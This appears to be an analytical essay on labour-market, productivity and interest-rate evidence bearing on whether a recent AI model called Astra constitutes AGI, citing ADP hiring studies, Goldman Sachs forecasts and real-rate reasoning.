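In an earlier paper, Anthropic economists McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but they did find suggestive signs that companies had slowed their hiring of younger people in exposed occupations. On hiring, Anthropic and the ADP study differ mostly in emphasis.

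The evidence on layoffs is less consistent. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses in California. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say it has produced suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, a pattern the ADP data do not show for young workers. Insurance claims are a good source of data on people who have lost a job, but new graduates who have never had one usually cannot claim.

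Smith cites data from August 2026 in which software developers' share of the American labour force was close to a record and rising. Yet software development is one of the exposed occupations in which ADP's data show fewer young people. Both trends would make sense if AI does the simple coding that companies once gave to beginners, and experienced developers direct it. In that case, current AI substitutes for some junior staff but does not match senior ones, which falls short of most definitions of AGI.

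### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher borrowing costs discourage companies from expanding, so they could explain slower hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this using a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points after allowing for interest rates. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI. But the measure is based on older episodes and may not capture what happened to office jobs after 2022.

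Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, and the remaining effect is only marginally significant. It is hard to say which figure is better, because if AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect along with the pandemic's.

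Part of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Overhiring explains part of this swing, but relative employment was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, and it kept falling for more than three years. Leaving out technology firms makes little difference.

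Overhiring is a better objection to another widely reported figure. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) notes that the report's researchers mention interest rates and pandemic hiring as possible causes alongside AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, when few companies had reorganised around AI. The 1.5 million figure also depends on extending a trend from years when the labour force was growing faster.

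Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link was much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records and still found the link. The different data may explain the different results. Fairlie and Wu, using the household survey, also found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to remote work.

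Researchers also define exposure to AI in different ways. The main ADP results use ratings from GPT-4 of how much a language model could help with each task. Other measures record what people ask Claude or Microsoft's Copilot to do. With five alternative measures, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%. But when the researchers ranked occupations by how often people use AI as an assistant, the most exposed fifth had some of the fastest growth. Whether AI-exposed jobs are shrinking may therefore depend on whether exposure means help or replacement.

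The newest hiring data complicate all of these explanations. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that job openings rose in October 2026 to 4.6% of all positions, filled and unfilled, the highest rate since May 2024. Finance and professional services led the increase, though both fields are supposed to be vulnerable to AI. Professional and business services also added 70,000 jobs that month. The openings are weaker evidence than the added jobs, because AI makes advertisements easy to write and employers may post some they have little intention of filling. One month of data doesn't establish a recovery, but these increases are not what we would expect if AI were steadily shutting people out of office work.

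### Goldman Sachs and the delayed wave

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs acknowledged in their mid-November outlook for 2027 that the year had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs, but that the layoff rate had stayed historically low. They expect hiring and firing to stay low for one more year before AI displaces workers on a larger scale. Claims for unemployment insurance were averaging 195,000 a week, which Goldman described as the lowest in the history of the series.

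The argument that AI's effect on employment will be delayed rests mostly on earlier recessions. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that automation disrupts employment only a little in a healthy economy and much more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as secretaries and machine operators, dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. A company may keep staff it no longer needs while profits are good, then discover it can manage without them when it has to cut costs. If so, job losses in a recession would show how much work AI had already taken over.

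Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people, during the transition. Over two years, that would add 640,000 layoffs a month, 40% more than normal. Over ten years, it would add 128,000 a month, an 8% increase, which could happen without a noticeable surge in any single month.

Richard Hanania, a political writer, doubts that the layoffs are merely delayed. In a November essay he argued that managers keep people for reasons other than output, such as having someone to share the blame, and that such norms limit how efficient an economy can become. His explanation works for a comfortable company with little competition, but it is less convincing for a business whose rivals have halved their costs. Goldman could also reply that managers can no longer afford to keep people for those reasons in a recession.

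Arvind Narayanan objects for a different reason. He argues that jobs will shift towards checking and supervision instead of disappearing. A recession could help test his view against Goldman's. Goldman's account would look more plausible if companies cut jobs exposed to AI much more deeply than similar unexposed ones and did not refill them in the recovery.

The word "delayed" could make any forecast impossible to disprove, but Goldman has at least given rough dates. It does not expect a recession in 2027, so a year without one would fit its view but do little to confirm it. Even if the wave arrived in 2028, it might result from models built after Astra, so it would not settle whether Brockman was right in September 2026.

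### Call centres

If AI were replacing a whole occupation, call centres would be a likely place to see it. The work is mostly language, companies already measure it closely, and many outsource it under contracts they can end. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues report that employment of early-career workers has declined substantially in occupations exposed to AI, including customer support. Their data cover only American employers, many of them large, and so leave out the countries to which companies outsource calls.

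Companies may need fewer beginners because AI answers the simple enquiries and leaves the difficult ones to experienced staff, much as Klarna's assistant did. Or they may be starting to replace the whole department with AI, letting it shrink as people leave. If the second explanation is right, the decline should spread to older customer-service workers.

Even a collapse in call-centre employment would be limited evidence of AGI, because a fairly narrow system could do the work. If employment there held up for several more years, that would be stronger evidence against a claim of AGI, because companies have long been trying to automate this work and few rules prevent them from doing so.

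### Productivity and growth

AI could do a lot of work without reducing employment if companies used it to produce more. That should raise productivity, or output per hour worked. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, puts American productivity growth at about 2.8% a year since 2023, according to Particle.news. From 2007 to 2019 it averaged about 1.5%. After three years at the higher rate, output per hour would be about 4% higher than at the older rate (1.028³ ÷ 1.015³ ≈ 1.04).

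Four per cent is a lot of output for an economy of this size, and AI may account for some of it. But American productivity also grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, when companies were adopting computers and the internet. Technologies far short of AGI have therefore produced growth of about 2.8% before. Other causes may also be contributing now. For instance, when companies hire few beginners, the average worker becomes more experienced, which alone can raise measured productivity.

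Spending on AI also raises output, whether or not the AI ever does useful work. When a company builds a data centre, GDP includes the building and any chips made in the country. Rainey attributes some of November's growth in manufacturing jobs to AI investment. Like Anthropic's purchase commitments, a boom in construction and equipment shows that investors expect something from AI.

Overall growth shows no sign of a transformation. Hanania cites World Bank figures showing that the world economy grew by 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2% it averaged from 2010 to 2019. Goldman forecasts American growth of 2.4% in 2027. These rates are far below the 10% that Satya Nadella proposed as the real benchmark for AGI. However, they mostly cover years before the disputed models existed, so growth in 2027 will be a better test of Astra than growth in 2025.

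### What interest rates reveal

Interest rates depend partly on what people expect, so they might respond to AGI years before employment does. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, 2024) makes this argument for AI that either greatly accelerates economic growth or kills everyone. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect to die also have less reason to save, because they would rather spend their money now. With less saving and more borrowing, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) should rise.

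A standard formula from economics shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer having something this year to having it next year, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1, and everyone expects 2% growth and no extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that growth will reach 10%, expected growth rises to 3.6% and the real rate to 4.6%. A 25% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 2.8% a year, and would add about 2.8 points to the real rate. We could not tell from high rates alone whether investors expected faster growth or feared extinction.

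*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning and adds share prices. If investors expected AGI, companies it could replace should lose value, while those that own it or supply what it needs should gain. The paper concluded that investors in 2023 thought transformative AGI unlikely by 2043. Share prices have since moved in the expected direction for some AI companies, but a very profitable technology short of AGI could also cause that.

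Real interest rates in late 2026 do not appear to reflect expectations of explosive growth. Hanania wrote in November that interest rates "look pretty normal". CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes rates as elevated, and Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists expected another increase. But inflation was 3.7%, so a loan at 5% would have a real rate of only 1.3% if lenders expected that inflation to continue. Central banks raise rates to fight inflation, so an increase in December would be little evidence about AGI.

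There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this signal. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Governments that borrow heavily and companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up, whether or not their lenders believe in AGI. Investors who are sure that AGI is coming can bet on higher rates, but they may lose money for years before they are proved right, so a well-informed minority may not move the market much.

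Even if we read the market accurately, we would learn what investors believe, not what a model can do. Bond traders have not examined OpenAI's internal models, and they could overestimate or underestimate Astra. They might also believe that Astra is AGI and still expect ordinary growth, because they agree with Narayanan that companies will be slow to use it. If real rates jumped after an outside evaluator published its results, the evaluator's report would be much better evidence than the jump.
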